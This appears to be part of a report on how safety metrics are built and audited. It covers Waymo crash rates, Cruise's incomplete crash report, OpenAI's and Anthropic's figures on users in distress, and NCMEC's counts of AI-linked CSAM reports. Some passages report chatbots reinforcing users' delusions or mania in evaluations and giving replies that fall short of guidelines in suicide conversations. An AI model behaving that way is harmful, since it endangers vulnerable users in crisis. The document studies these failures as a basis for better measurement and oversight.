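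Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than human drivers', with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The Austin figure is of little use because it is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

The result depends heavily on step 3. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample before the researchers sorted them by severity, and the study's counts yield three different rates.

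| Waymo crashes included | Number | Rate per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Police report likely or possible | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Police report likely | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

A critic could use the top row to call Waymo nearly twice as dangerous as a human driver, and the company could use the bottom row to call it eight times as safe. Both claims would rest on real crash and mileage data. The top row is the least fair comparison because it counts a robotaxi's scratched bumper but not a human driver's.

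The middle row rests on the researchers' judgement, which they call the study's main limitation. They tested it against the reports' own notes, which recorded police involvement in 68 per cent of the yes cases, 42 per cent of the maybes and 16 per cent of the noes, so the sorting clearly tracked police involvement to some degree. The percentages don't quite support Teoh and colleagues' conclusion that their estimate is, if anything, too high. Sixteen per cent of the 577 noes is about 92 crashes, and adding the other two groups gives roughly 180 with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 the researchers kept. Police may have become involved in some of those 92 only because one of the vehicles was a robotaxi.

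### Building a fair human baseline

Human drivers' crash records are incomplete too. Teoh and colleagues cite a federal estimate that more than half of US crashes in 2019 went unreported to the police. If that holds for these cities, the human rate for crashes of every kind is at least 8.1 per million miles, above even Waymo's 7.4. This adjustment is an alternative to sorting crash descriptions, but it assumes that unreported human crashes resemble the minor ones that robotaxi companies have to report.

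Reporting habits also differ between cities. In the table, human drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco had nearly the same rate of injury crashes, but the rate of crashes without injury (the total minus injury crashes) was 3.30 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.13 in San Francisco. Drivers in Phoenix are unlikely to have three times as many minor collisions when their injury rate is so similar. Part of the gap is probably due to the damage threshold for a police report, which is $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California. The thresholds can't explain all of it, because Los Angeles is also in California and has a rate of 2.28.

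For all crashes, Waymo's advantage was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. For injury crashes, it was 81 per cent in Phoenix and 76 per cent in San Francisco. The smaller advantage for all crashes in San Francisco may therefore reflect what people there report more than how Waymo's cars drive, although the injury figures come from only twelve Waymo crashes in the two cities combined.

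Crash rates also depend on the type of road. Suppose human drivers have 5 crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 on motorways, and drive equally far on each, so their average is 3. A robotaxi that stays on city streets and has 4 crashes per million miles would look a third worse than human drivers, although it is a fifth better than they are on the same streets. The researchers avoided this error by excluding motorways.

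They could not match the roads exactly. Their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate, and they had no mileage by speed limit or time of day. The mix of cities makes little difference. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 and Waymo's advantage from 68 to 67 per cent.

In 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes the car was empty, which lowers the injury rate because there was nobody inside to hurt. This is a benefit of driverless cars, but it doesn't measure how well they drive, and it could disappear if empty robotaxis add a lot of traffic.

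The comparison also depends on which human drivers are in the baseline. The baseline includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, because they are part of real traffic, so a robotaxi could beat the average and still drive worse than a careful, sober person.

Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. Human drivers had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so they would have about one in 50 million miles. Waymo had none over that distance, but by the rule of three its true rate could still be as high as 0.06 per million miles, almost three times the human rate.

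Nobody is obliged to check Waymo's mileage, but a modest exaggeration would not change the result. Waymo's crash rate would equal the human rate only if it had driven about 16 million miles and claimed 50 million. A more serious problem is that the comparison covers only one company, because publishing mileage is voluntary. Cruise had 41 qualifying driverless crashes, but its rate cannot be calculated without published mileage. Companies with good results have more reason to publish, so Waymo's rate is a poor guide to the industry's.

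In the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with a human benchmark. They reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo supplied the mileage data, and its team built the benchmark from public crash data, adjusted for crashes that people do not report.

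The insurers' institute and Waymo both used Waymo's mileage and crash reports, but the institute built its own human baseline from police and highway records. Its agreement with Waymo about the direction of the result is therefore useful evidence, though not wholly independent, because the two teams shared that data and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. Still, no plausible correction to the baseline comes close to removing a gap this large.

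A crash rate also omits harm that involves no crash. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars obstructing emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. If a patient died because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance without hitting anything, the death would not appear in the crash reports.

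### Disengagements, an easier number to improve

Before crash rates were available, journalists often ranked self-driving companies by *disengagements*, the times when the technology failed or a test driver had to take over for safety. California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing with a permit to report these every year. Companies also reported their test miles, so disengagements per mile could be calculated from the start.

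The disengagement rate was still a poor measure of safety. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu had one disengagement per 18,050 miles and Waymo one per 13,219. Baidu's better rate was based on only 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles.

A company could improve its disengagement rate by testing somewhere easier. Suppose its drivers take over once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs. It would report 100 disengagements if it drove 100,000 miles downtown, but only 24 if it moved 80,000 of those miles to the suburbs. The rate would fall by 76 per cent with no change to the software. The company could also tell its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would lower the count but make the tests more dangerous.

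Careful developers test their cars in situations the cars cannot yet handle, so they may record more disengagements than complacent developers. A company can also lower its crash rate by choosing easy roads, but comparing that rate with the rate for human drivers on the same roads will largely reveal this. Disengagements have no human equivalent, and a car running without a driver has nobody on board to take over.

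In 2025 the department proposed replacing the yearly disengagement report with reports on defined kinds of system failure. California also requires companies testing these cars to report any crash that causes an injury or any amount of property damage. That threshold is lower than the federal one, so the same fleet can have more crashes in California's files than in NHTSA's.

### What Cruise left out

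On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her as well. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), the version then in force, required Cruise to report within one day. The company filed on time, but its report described the collision and left out the dragging.

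Cruise had video of the whole event and met state and federal officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had relied on the video to disclose the dragging and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned it aloud. Poor internet connections had probably interrupted the video in some meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had meant to deceive them.

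On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and within days the company stopped driverless operations across the country. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. The fines came later:

- In June 2024, California's Public Utilities Commission imposed a penalty of $112,500.
- In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully, and to improve its reporting under the agency's supervision.
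- In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000, and the prosecutors deferred the case.

That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

The legal duty led Cruise to file a report on time, and an incident count would have been correct, since Cruise declared one crash with one injured pedestrian. But its description of the crash was false, and the description mattered more for NHTSA's purposes, because the order exists to find defects like a car pulling over with a person trapped beneath it.

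The omission also matters because the insurers' institute sorts crashes using the companies' own descriptions. A company that consistently played down its collisions could move some of them from "maybe" to "no" and lower its rate. This crash was too severe to be moved that way, and nothing suggests that Waymo consistently plays down its collisions. But NHTSA has no routine check that would reveal the practice, and companies may redact parts of their descriptions.

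Some companies had told NHTSA that one-day reports were likely to contain mistakes, which was an argument for the five-day deadline adopted in 2025. Haste is a poor explanation for Cruise's report because, according to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials on 3 October.

The law did provide a penalty once the truth emerged. Cruise faced prosecution because it had given false information to a federal agency that was entitled to the facts. A company that left the same fact out of a voluntary safety report might have faced a complaint about misleading the public, which is harder to prove. Cruise's fines were small, about $2.1 million in total, but losing its permits did far more damage. California could suspend them only because driverless cars needed permits to operate.

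One exposed case cannot show how often companies' false reports go undetected. Ford's late discovery of two fatal crashes suggests that ignorance is at least as large a problem as dishonesty, and a penalty for false statements cannot make a company report crashes it never hears of. Robotaxi crashes are also unusually hard to hide. They happen in public and often involve another driver, a police officer or a hospital that can contradict the company's account. When a chatbot harms someone in a private conversation, the company may hold the only record.

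## OpenAI's figures on users in distress: a rate published by choice

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. No law or pledge required it to do so, whereas signatories of the EU's disinformation code must report specified indicators. The estimates come from private conversations that outsiders cannot see, so readers cannot verify the numbers or the method.

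### Distress among users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for three kinds of distress. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the shares of users into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
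| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The same person can appear in more than one row, so the last column does not add up to 3 million separate people. The two suicide percentages also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs.

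These prevalence figures describe what users wrote, not what ChatGPT did to them. A man who was suicidal before he opened the app and then called the helpline it suggested counts the same as a man the chatbot encouraged to kill himself. The figures leave out a woman who follows dangerous advice without sounding distressed. The emotional attachment figure comes closest to a harm metric because people form the attachment to the product, but OpenAI still counts signs of attachment, not its effects on people's lives.

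Any service as large as ChatGPT will have many users in crisis. Platformer cites a finding that 12.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers a whole year and includes people who told nobody, so the fact that it is much higher than OpenAI's 0.15 per cent is not evidence that ChatGPT's users are unusually healthy.

The weekly period also makes a large difference. If 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly total would be between 1.2 million (the same people every week) and about 62 million (different people every week). OpenAI gave no monthly or yearly rate that would narrow this range.

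### Replies that fall short

OpenAI also estimated how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in distress. It compared an updated version of GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, with the version released that August. Replies that did not fully comply with the company's guidelines became 65 per cent less common, both in conversations about psychosis and mania and in those about suicide and self-harm. The fall was about 80 per cent for emotional reliance.

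This is closer to a measure of harm from the product, but OpenAI published only the relative change. A 65 per cent fall could mean that non-compliant replies went from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent. If each of the 1.2 million people received one critical reply a week, the first case would leave 42,000 non-compliant replies a week and the second 4,200. Not every non-compliant reply is harmful, either, since a reply can presumably miss part of a guideline without hurting anyone.

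The post also reports results from deliberately hard tests. OpenAI built each test from more than 1,000 conversations likely to provoke a bad reply, and software graded the answers. The last two columns of the table compare the fall in failures on these tests, calculated from the scores, with the estimated fall in real use.

| Subject | Earlier GPT-5, compliant | Updated GPT-5, compliant | Fall in failures on the test | Fall in real use |
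|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 80% |

OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic, so the 9 per cent failure rate on suicide does not mean that 9 per cent of suicidal users get a bad answer. The tests are also not a reliable guide to how much responses improved in real use. Failures fell far more on the psychosis test than on the suicide test, yet the estimated fall in real use was the same for both.

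Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies. They found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Clinicians who judged the same reply agreed on whether it was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which OpenAI describes as "fair" reliability.

How good 71 per cent agreement is depends on how many replies the clinicians approved. Two clinicians who each approved half of all replies at random would agree 50 per cent of the time. If each approved 80 per cent at random, they would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), and 71 per cent would be barely better than chance. The agreement figure also applies only to judgements of the model's replies. OpenAI did not report how often clinicians agree that a *user* is in distress, and the three prevalence rates depend on that judgement.

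### Detecting a rare condition

A detector can classify almost everyone correctly and still be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose 1 million people use a chatbot in a week and 1,500 of them show signs of suicidal planning. The company's software finds 80 per cent of these cases (its *recall*) and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else (its *false-positive rate*).

| | Users | Flagged |
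|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal planning | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Everyone else | 998,500 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 2,200 |

Only 55 per cent of the flagged users are real cases, a share known as the detector's *precision*. A company that published the flagged share would report 0.22 per cent when the true share is 0.15 per cent, overstating the problem by almost half even though the detector missed 300 real cases.

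Anyone who knows the detector's error rates can correct the estimate. Let *p* be the true share of users, *q* the flagged share, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. The flagged users are the true cases that the detector finds plus the others whom it flags by mistake:

*q* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example, this is (0.22% − 0.1%) / (80% − 0.1%), or 0.15 per cent. Epidemiologists use the same correction for screening tests and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

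The difficulty is knowing *f* precisely enough. Here is what the same 2,200 flags would imply if the company had misjudged its false-positive rate.

| Real false-positive rate | True share of users |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 0.10% | 0.15% |
| 0.15% | 0.09% |
| 0.20% | 0.02% |

The detector's error differs by 5 users in 10,000 between the first two rows, which changes the estimate by about half a million people on a service with 800 million weekly users. Errors in recall affect the estimate less. If the detector found 70 per cent of cases instead of 80, the corrected share would rise only to 0.17 per cent.

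OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it must accept some false positives to find a useful share of real cases, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. But it did not publish its precision or recall, or say whether 0.15 per cent is the share it flagged or a share corrected for errors.

Definitions can matter even more than errors. Epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarises a *JAMA Network Open* study in which McBain and colleagues ran one classifier (software that sorts text into categories) on 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. They counted 0.21 per cent of the conversations as being about mental health when they required a real person seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90 per cent, 23 times as many, when any mental health content was enough.

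The researchers reported how their classifier performed on 370 conversations that people had labelled by hand. It found 87 per cent of the true cases and correctly passed over 95 per cent of the rest, which means a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. If 4.90 per cent is the flagged share, false positives alone would account for all of it, and the formula would put the true share slightly below zero. The 5 per cent therefore cannot hold exactly for the whole collection. Perhaps the 370 conversations contained more borderline cases, or the sample was too small. An auditor should therefore be wary of error rates from a small test set.

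### Calls for proof

The day after OpenAI's announcement, the *New York Times* ran an opinion article by Steven Adler, who had led safety work at the company until late 2024. He wanted OpenAI to prove that it had dealt with the problem rather than ask for trust. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes his earlier warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. She points out that the subtitle of OpenAI's post advertised the 65 to 80 per cent improvement.

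Adler's warning fits the improvement figures better than the prevalence figures. A company concerned only with its image would probably not have disclosed that more than a million people a week discuss suicide with its chatbot. OpenAI could still have chosen the definition that gave the lowest number, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

Three former federal consumer-protection officials made more specific complaints in a 2025 paper for Georgetown Law: OpenAI had not explained why it measured these conditions and left out others, such as substance abuse, had not described its method in detail, and had not promised to update the figures regularly. They call for independent audits that government agencies can at least review, and for repeated measurements that would show whether harm is falling.

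The broader argument for such reporting is older than OpenAI's figures. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that chatbot companies should publish transparency reports, as social media companies do. For each type of harmful output, a report would have to:

- define the harm and explain how the company detects it;
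- state how often users encountered it during the period;
- describe how the company enforces its rules, where a user broke them, and how well this works;
- describe safeguards such as filters, and how well those work.

OpenAI's post covers part of this list. It describes safeguards and estimates how much they helped, but it includes little about detection, and it reports how often users are in distress rather than how often replies are harmful. An absolute rate of bad replies to people in crisis would come much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor asked for.

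They also answered the objection about cost. A company can estimate a rate from a sample of conversations, and software can pick out the ones that need a human reader. They argued that full automation is impossible because a company that could detect every harmful output automatically could block it. Their argument is strong for false medical advice or defamation, where an expert can often identify the error by reading the reply, but weaker for psychological harm, which may build up over months and depend on things the user never typed.

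OpenAI warned that later measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones" because its tools will change. The warning is fair, and a company should not keep a poor detector merely to preserve a trend. But if the company in the example halved its false-positive rate to 0.05 per cent, the flagged share would drop from 0.22 to 0.17 per cent even though users were as distressed as before. The company can prevent this confusion by running the old and new detectors on the same week of conversations and publishing both results.

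### Has anyone repeated the measurement?

OpenAI does not appear to have published the three rates again in the year that followed. Most of its later figures come from tests. In September 2026 it released a benchmark that, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), was the work of more than 80 licensed experts. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that the benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, 28.3 per cent of them emergencies. One of OpenAI's own models graded the answers. The mix of topics does not reflect how often they come up in ChatGPT, so the scores cannot be used to update the three rates.

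The company has also reported that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 per cent of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86 per cent for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. In October 2026 it issued its first report on teenagers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* describes figures from real use, including that fewer than 2 per cent of teenagers chat for over three hours straight. Time spent is easier to measure than distress, but short conversations can also be dangerous.

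The same day, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, reported that the teen version often alerted parents late or not at all when its test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active. The non-profit answered that it had linked some accounts for long enough and that none of its test accounts produced timely alerts. Outsiders cannot determine how often alerts fail for real families, because the non-profit's data come from about a dozen invented accounts and OpenAI's records are internal.

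OpenAI can publish data over time when it chooses to. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) draws on Signals, OpenAI's collection of aggregated data that tracks how people use ChatGPT over time. By September 2026 the service had more than a billion weekly users. If the share showing signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 0.15 per cent, their number would have risen from 1.2 to 1.5 million a week, but a second estimate would be needed to show whether the rate had changed.

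Anthropic has come closer to publishing a series of figures. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads users to form a distorted view of reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic estimated that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion.

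Anthropic's rate of 0.077 per cent is close to OpenAI's 0.07 per cent for possible psychosis or mania, but the two cannot be used to rank the products because OpenAI's is a share of users and Anthropic's is a share of conversations. If each Claude user had ten conversations a week, and every troubling conversation involved a different person, 0.077 per cent of conversations would involve 0.77 per cent of users. Anthropic's measure also covers the chatbot's part in the exchange, which makes it closer to a harm metric, although it detects a risk of harm rather than harm itself.

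Anthropic also found that conversations with moderate or severe potential became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, according to The Decoder. The company could not determine why, but suggested that its user base had changed or that people had become more willing to raise vulnerable subjects. Publishing an unexplained rise is some evidence against the suspicion that companies release only good news. But this was a single study, and Anthropic did not commit to publishing another figure.

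### What outsiders have confirmed

Independent evidence suggests that chatbots have become better at handling a crisis. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between simulated users and 77 model versions from about eight developers. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did so in 69 to 82 per cent. Transluce could test these older models only through the developer API, so they may have behaved differently in the consumer apps.

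The evaluation supports OpenAI's claim that its models improved, but it could not check the prevalence figures. Transluce chose its 157 simulated users partly to represent difficult cases. To make the simulated users realistic, the companies scanned a week of real chats and passed on anonymised patterns, not the conversations (Fried and Mills, 2026, *AI safety gaps*).

Transluce is fairly independent of AI companies, but not completely. It took no money from them in 2025, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 per cent of its revenue that year came from Anthropic employees' personal donations and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees'. Transluce also published a template of its agreements with the companies, so readers can at least see the terms on which it gained access.

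Other researchers collect accounts of harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 reports from a survey, of which 11 mention suicidal thoughts and 4 a death by suicide. Mills Rodrigo reports in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (2026) that the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has gathered almost 450 accounts of delusional episodes. Like the incident databases, these collections have no denominator, and people who volunteer their stories are not a random sample.

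Clinics can add diagnoses that chat logs lack. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study at one large medical centre where 61 per cent of the cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. This could mean that chatbots help to trigger the illness, or that people in its early stages turn to chatbots. OpenAI's detector could not distinguish between these explanations either, because patients may type the same messages in both cases.

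A measure of distress from outside the chats can also test one based on them. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) compares people's chat histories with their scores on a standard depression questionnaire. Mental health was the subject of 5.7 per cent of conversations among those who scored 10 or more, the usual cut-off for moderate depression, and 3.1 per cent among the others. The difference is modest, so the subject of someone's chats alone would be a poor way to tell whether they are depressed.

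### How social media companies sample harm

Social media companies have been estimating rare harms for longer than OpenAI. Meta has published prevalence figures for Facebook since 2018. It samples views of content, has reviewers judge whether the content broke its rules, and reports the share of views that went to violating content. YouTube's *violative view rate*, public since 2021, applies the same method to videos. YouTube estimated the rate at 0.16 to 0.18 per cent of views for the last quarter of 2020.

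Counting views gives more weight to a post that a million people saw than to one that nobody saw. It also measures what the service showed its users. The chatbot equivalent would be the share of replies that were harmful. OpenAI's prevalence figures are more like a count of how many Facebook users seem unhappy.

Both companies measure violations of their own rules, so a rule change can alter the rate. When Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, some posts that had counted as violations no longer did.

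Meta also hired the accounting firm EY to assess its enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY concluded in 2022 that Meta had stated the figures fairly and had effective internal controls. No chatbot company seems to have commissioned this kind of metric audit for its distress figures. The audit was limited because Meta chose and paid the auditor, and EY judged the numbers by Meta's own definitions. A clean result could show that Meta had counted violations of its rules properly, but not that the rules covered everything harmful.

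Simple random sampling works less well for chatbots. OpenAI estimates that only 0.01 per cent of messages show possible psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 100,000 would contain about ten. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.018 per cent. Reviewers would also have to read all 100,000 private messages to find those ten.

### What an audit of a chatbot figure would need

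An auditor would first need a definition of what to count and a unit (message, conversation or user), both fixed for the whole period. A definition of suicidal planning would have to specify whether a novelist's research, a worried parent's question or a joke counts.

The next step is access to two samples, one of users the detector flagged and one of users it did not. Checking the flagged users shows how many flags are false, but the missed cases are all among the unflagged users. In the earlier example, the detector missed 300 people among nearly a million unflagged users. Auditors who reviewed 1,000 flagged users and 50,000 unflagged ones would expect to find about 550 real cases among the flagged users and 15 among the unflagged. That would be enough to place the true share between roughly 0.14 and 0.17 per cent, but nearly all the work would go into finding the 15 missed cases.

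Software could reduce the reading by ranking unflagged users by how likely they seem to be in distress, provided it isn't the company's own detector, which would tend to miss the same people again. Planting conversations by simulated users, like Transluce's, would be an easy way to estimate recall, though simulated users may express distress more clearly than real ones.

At least two clinicians should label each conversation without knowing how the detector classified it, so that the auditor can publish how often they agree. If they agree only about as often as OpenAI's clinicians did on replies, the uncertainty in the labels could easily exceed the sampling error. The published figure should then come with a range that accounts for both.

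Privacy is the hardest condition to meet, because people in crisis tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes one arrangement Anthropic has tried. Researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each asked questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic's system analysed the conversations internally and gave the researchers only aggregate findings.

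That protects users well, but an outsider who sees only totals cannot tell whether the system labelled a particular conversation correctly. To audit the metric, someone independent has to read at least some of the text. A workable compromise would let a few clinicians, bound by confidentiality, read conversations on the company's own systems after software has removed names and other identifying details. The clinicians would take away only counts. Some identifying details would survive in long personal conversations, so the company should tell users about these reviews.

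## Reports of AI-related child abuse material: a legal duty and what its counts show

Federal law requires a US company that finds suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on its service to report it, whereas OpenAI could choose whether to publish its figures on users in distress. CSAM reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that Congress established. Since 2023 NCMEC has counted the reports that involve generative AI. Its first total for 2025 was 1.5 million, up from 67,000 the year before, but most of the increase turned out to be false alarms from Amazon.

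### Who must report, and what the AI label means

The duty begins when a company becomes aware of suspected CSAM. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended it to the online enticement of children and to child sex trafficking. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, just over 300 companies filed about 21.2 million reports in 2025, and the public added 170,000. NCMEC passes the reports to police forces in the United States and abroad.

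As with the robotaxi order, a company that searches more thoroughly has more to report. NCMEC shares a list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but companies can choose whether to use it. At the end of 2025, 78 companies had access to the list.

A change in the law can also affect the totals. Online platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the rise to the REPORT Act, which widened the duty to report. However, Axios' *Blackburn presses Big Tech on REPORT Act compliance* (2025) describes a senator's letters to four companies, including Google and Discord, whose reports had dropped sharply.

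Since October 2023, companies have been able to flag a file as AI-generated on the reporting form, and NCMEC's staff also label files. Between 2023 and 2025, the staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies flagged just over 11,000. NCMEC's count of AI-linked reports is broader than either figure because it includes chats and other activity in which AI played some part.

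Pfefferkorn (2026) explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the company's flag is ambiguous. She and her Stanford colleagues had interviewed staff at AI companies, other online providers and NCMEC. According to the form's technical documentation, the flag is only for files believed to be AI-generated. In practice, companies also used it for text requests, for known images that users had uploaded to an AI tool, and for known images in a model's training data. A reader of the report could not tell these cases apart unless the company added an explanation.

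### From 4,700 to 1.5 million, and back to 400,000

| Period | AI-linked reports |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| January–June 2024 | 6,835 |
| All of 2024 | 67,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 440,419 |
| All of 2025, as first published | 1.5 million |
| All of 2025, revised | more than 400,000 |

The half-year figures come from NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page now gives the revised total for 2025, and an earlier version of the page gave 1.5 million. NCMEC does not appear to have published a total for any part of 2026.

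Amazon withdrew almost 1.1 million reports after NCMEC had already counted many of them in its total for the first half of 2025. As a result, the revised total for the whole year is smaller than the unrevised total for the first six months, so subtracting one from the other does not give a valid count for the second half.

The 2024 total may need a similar correction, but Amazon's published corrections cover only 2025. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon filed 30,759 reports in 2024 through Amazon AI Services, the account it uses to report what it finds in training data. If they all carried the AI label, they made up almost half of that year's 67,000.

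### A million false alarms

In January 2026 a Bloomberg investigation, which appeared in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), traced the reports to Amazon's scans of public web data. Amazon scanned the data before training its models on it, and none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The software computed a fingerprint, or *hash*, for each file and compared it with the hashes of known abuse images. Similar pictures can have similar hashes, which helps to catch altered copies, and Amazon deliberately set a loose threshold for what counted as a match.

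Human reviewers later checked the 1,098,047 matches and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, as Amazon (2026) told Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, in April. The company retracted the other 1,093,671. The scanner's precision was therefore 0.4 per cent, or one real case in 251 flags.

As with rare signs of distress in chats, even a low error rate can produce that result. Amazon says in its 2025 transparency report that it scanned billions of items. If that means at least 2 billion, no more than about one innocent item in 1,800 was flagged. Verified CSAM came to roughly two items per million. The mistake was to report every match before anyone had looked at it.

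Investigators could not use any of the reports as Amazon first filed them, because the reports named no suspect or location, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the file nor its hash. A picture from the open web often has no identifiable user attached, so an arrest was unlikely from the start, but with the picture's web address NCMEC could have asked the host to take it down. Amazon told Bloomberg that it did not have the data for an actionable report. By April, Amazon had found addresses for at least some of the verified images and passed them on, so some of the data was missing because of how Amazon had designed its system.

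Amazon and NCMEC both had chances to clear this up earlier. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* includes Amazon's statement that it warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not be actionable. But NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned of the false positives only in January 2026. Amazon also helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, which is awkward for NCMEC because it judges the quality of Amazon's reports. NCMEC still criticised the company in public.

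Meanwhile, the public had misinterpreted the reports. In July 2025 the *New York Times* put the number of AI-related reports at 485,000 for the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. The paper corrected the story a day later to say that the number also included attempts to create such images. Techdirt points out that the correction still did not describe what most of the reports were. A press release for a Senate bill on AI training data cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

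### What the other reports describe

Amazon's scanning accounts for roughly three quarters of the apparent rise in 2025. Without the retracted reports, the total still grew about sixfold, from 67,000 to more than 400,000. NCMEC breaks down the remaining reports as follows, and each number is a minimum.

| What the report describes | Reports | Share of 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A company found CSAM in training data | 12,000 | 3% |
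| A user generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 | 2% |
| A user uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to generate CSAM | 30,000 | 8% |
| A user engaged with or altered a CSAM file using AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 | 36% |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 | 1% |
| AI was involved, but the report does not show how | 200,000 | 50% |

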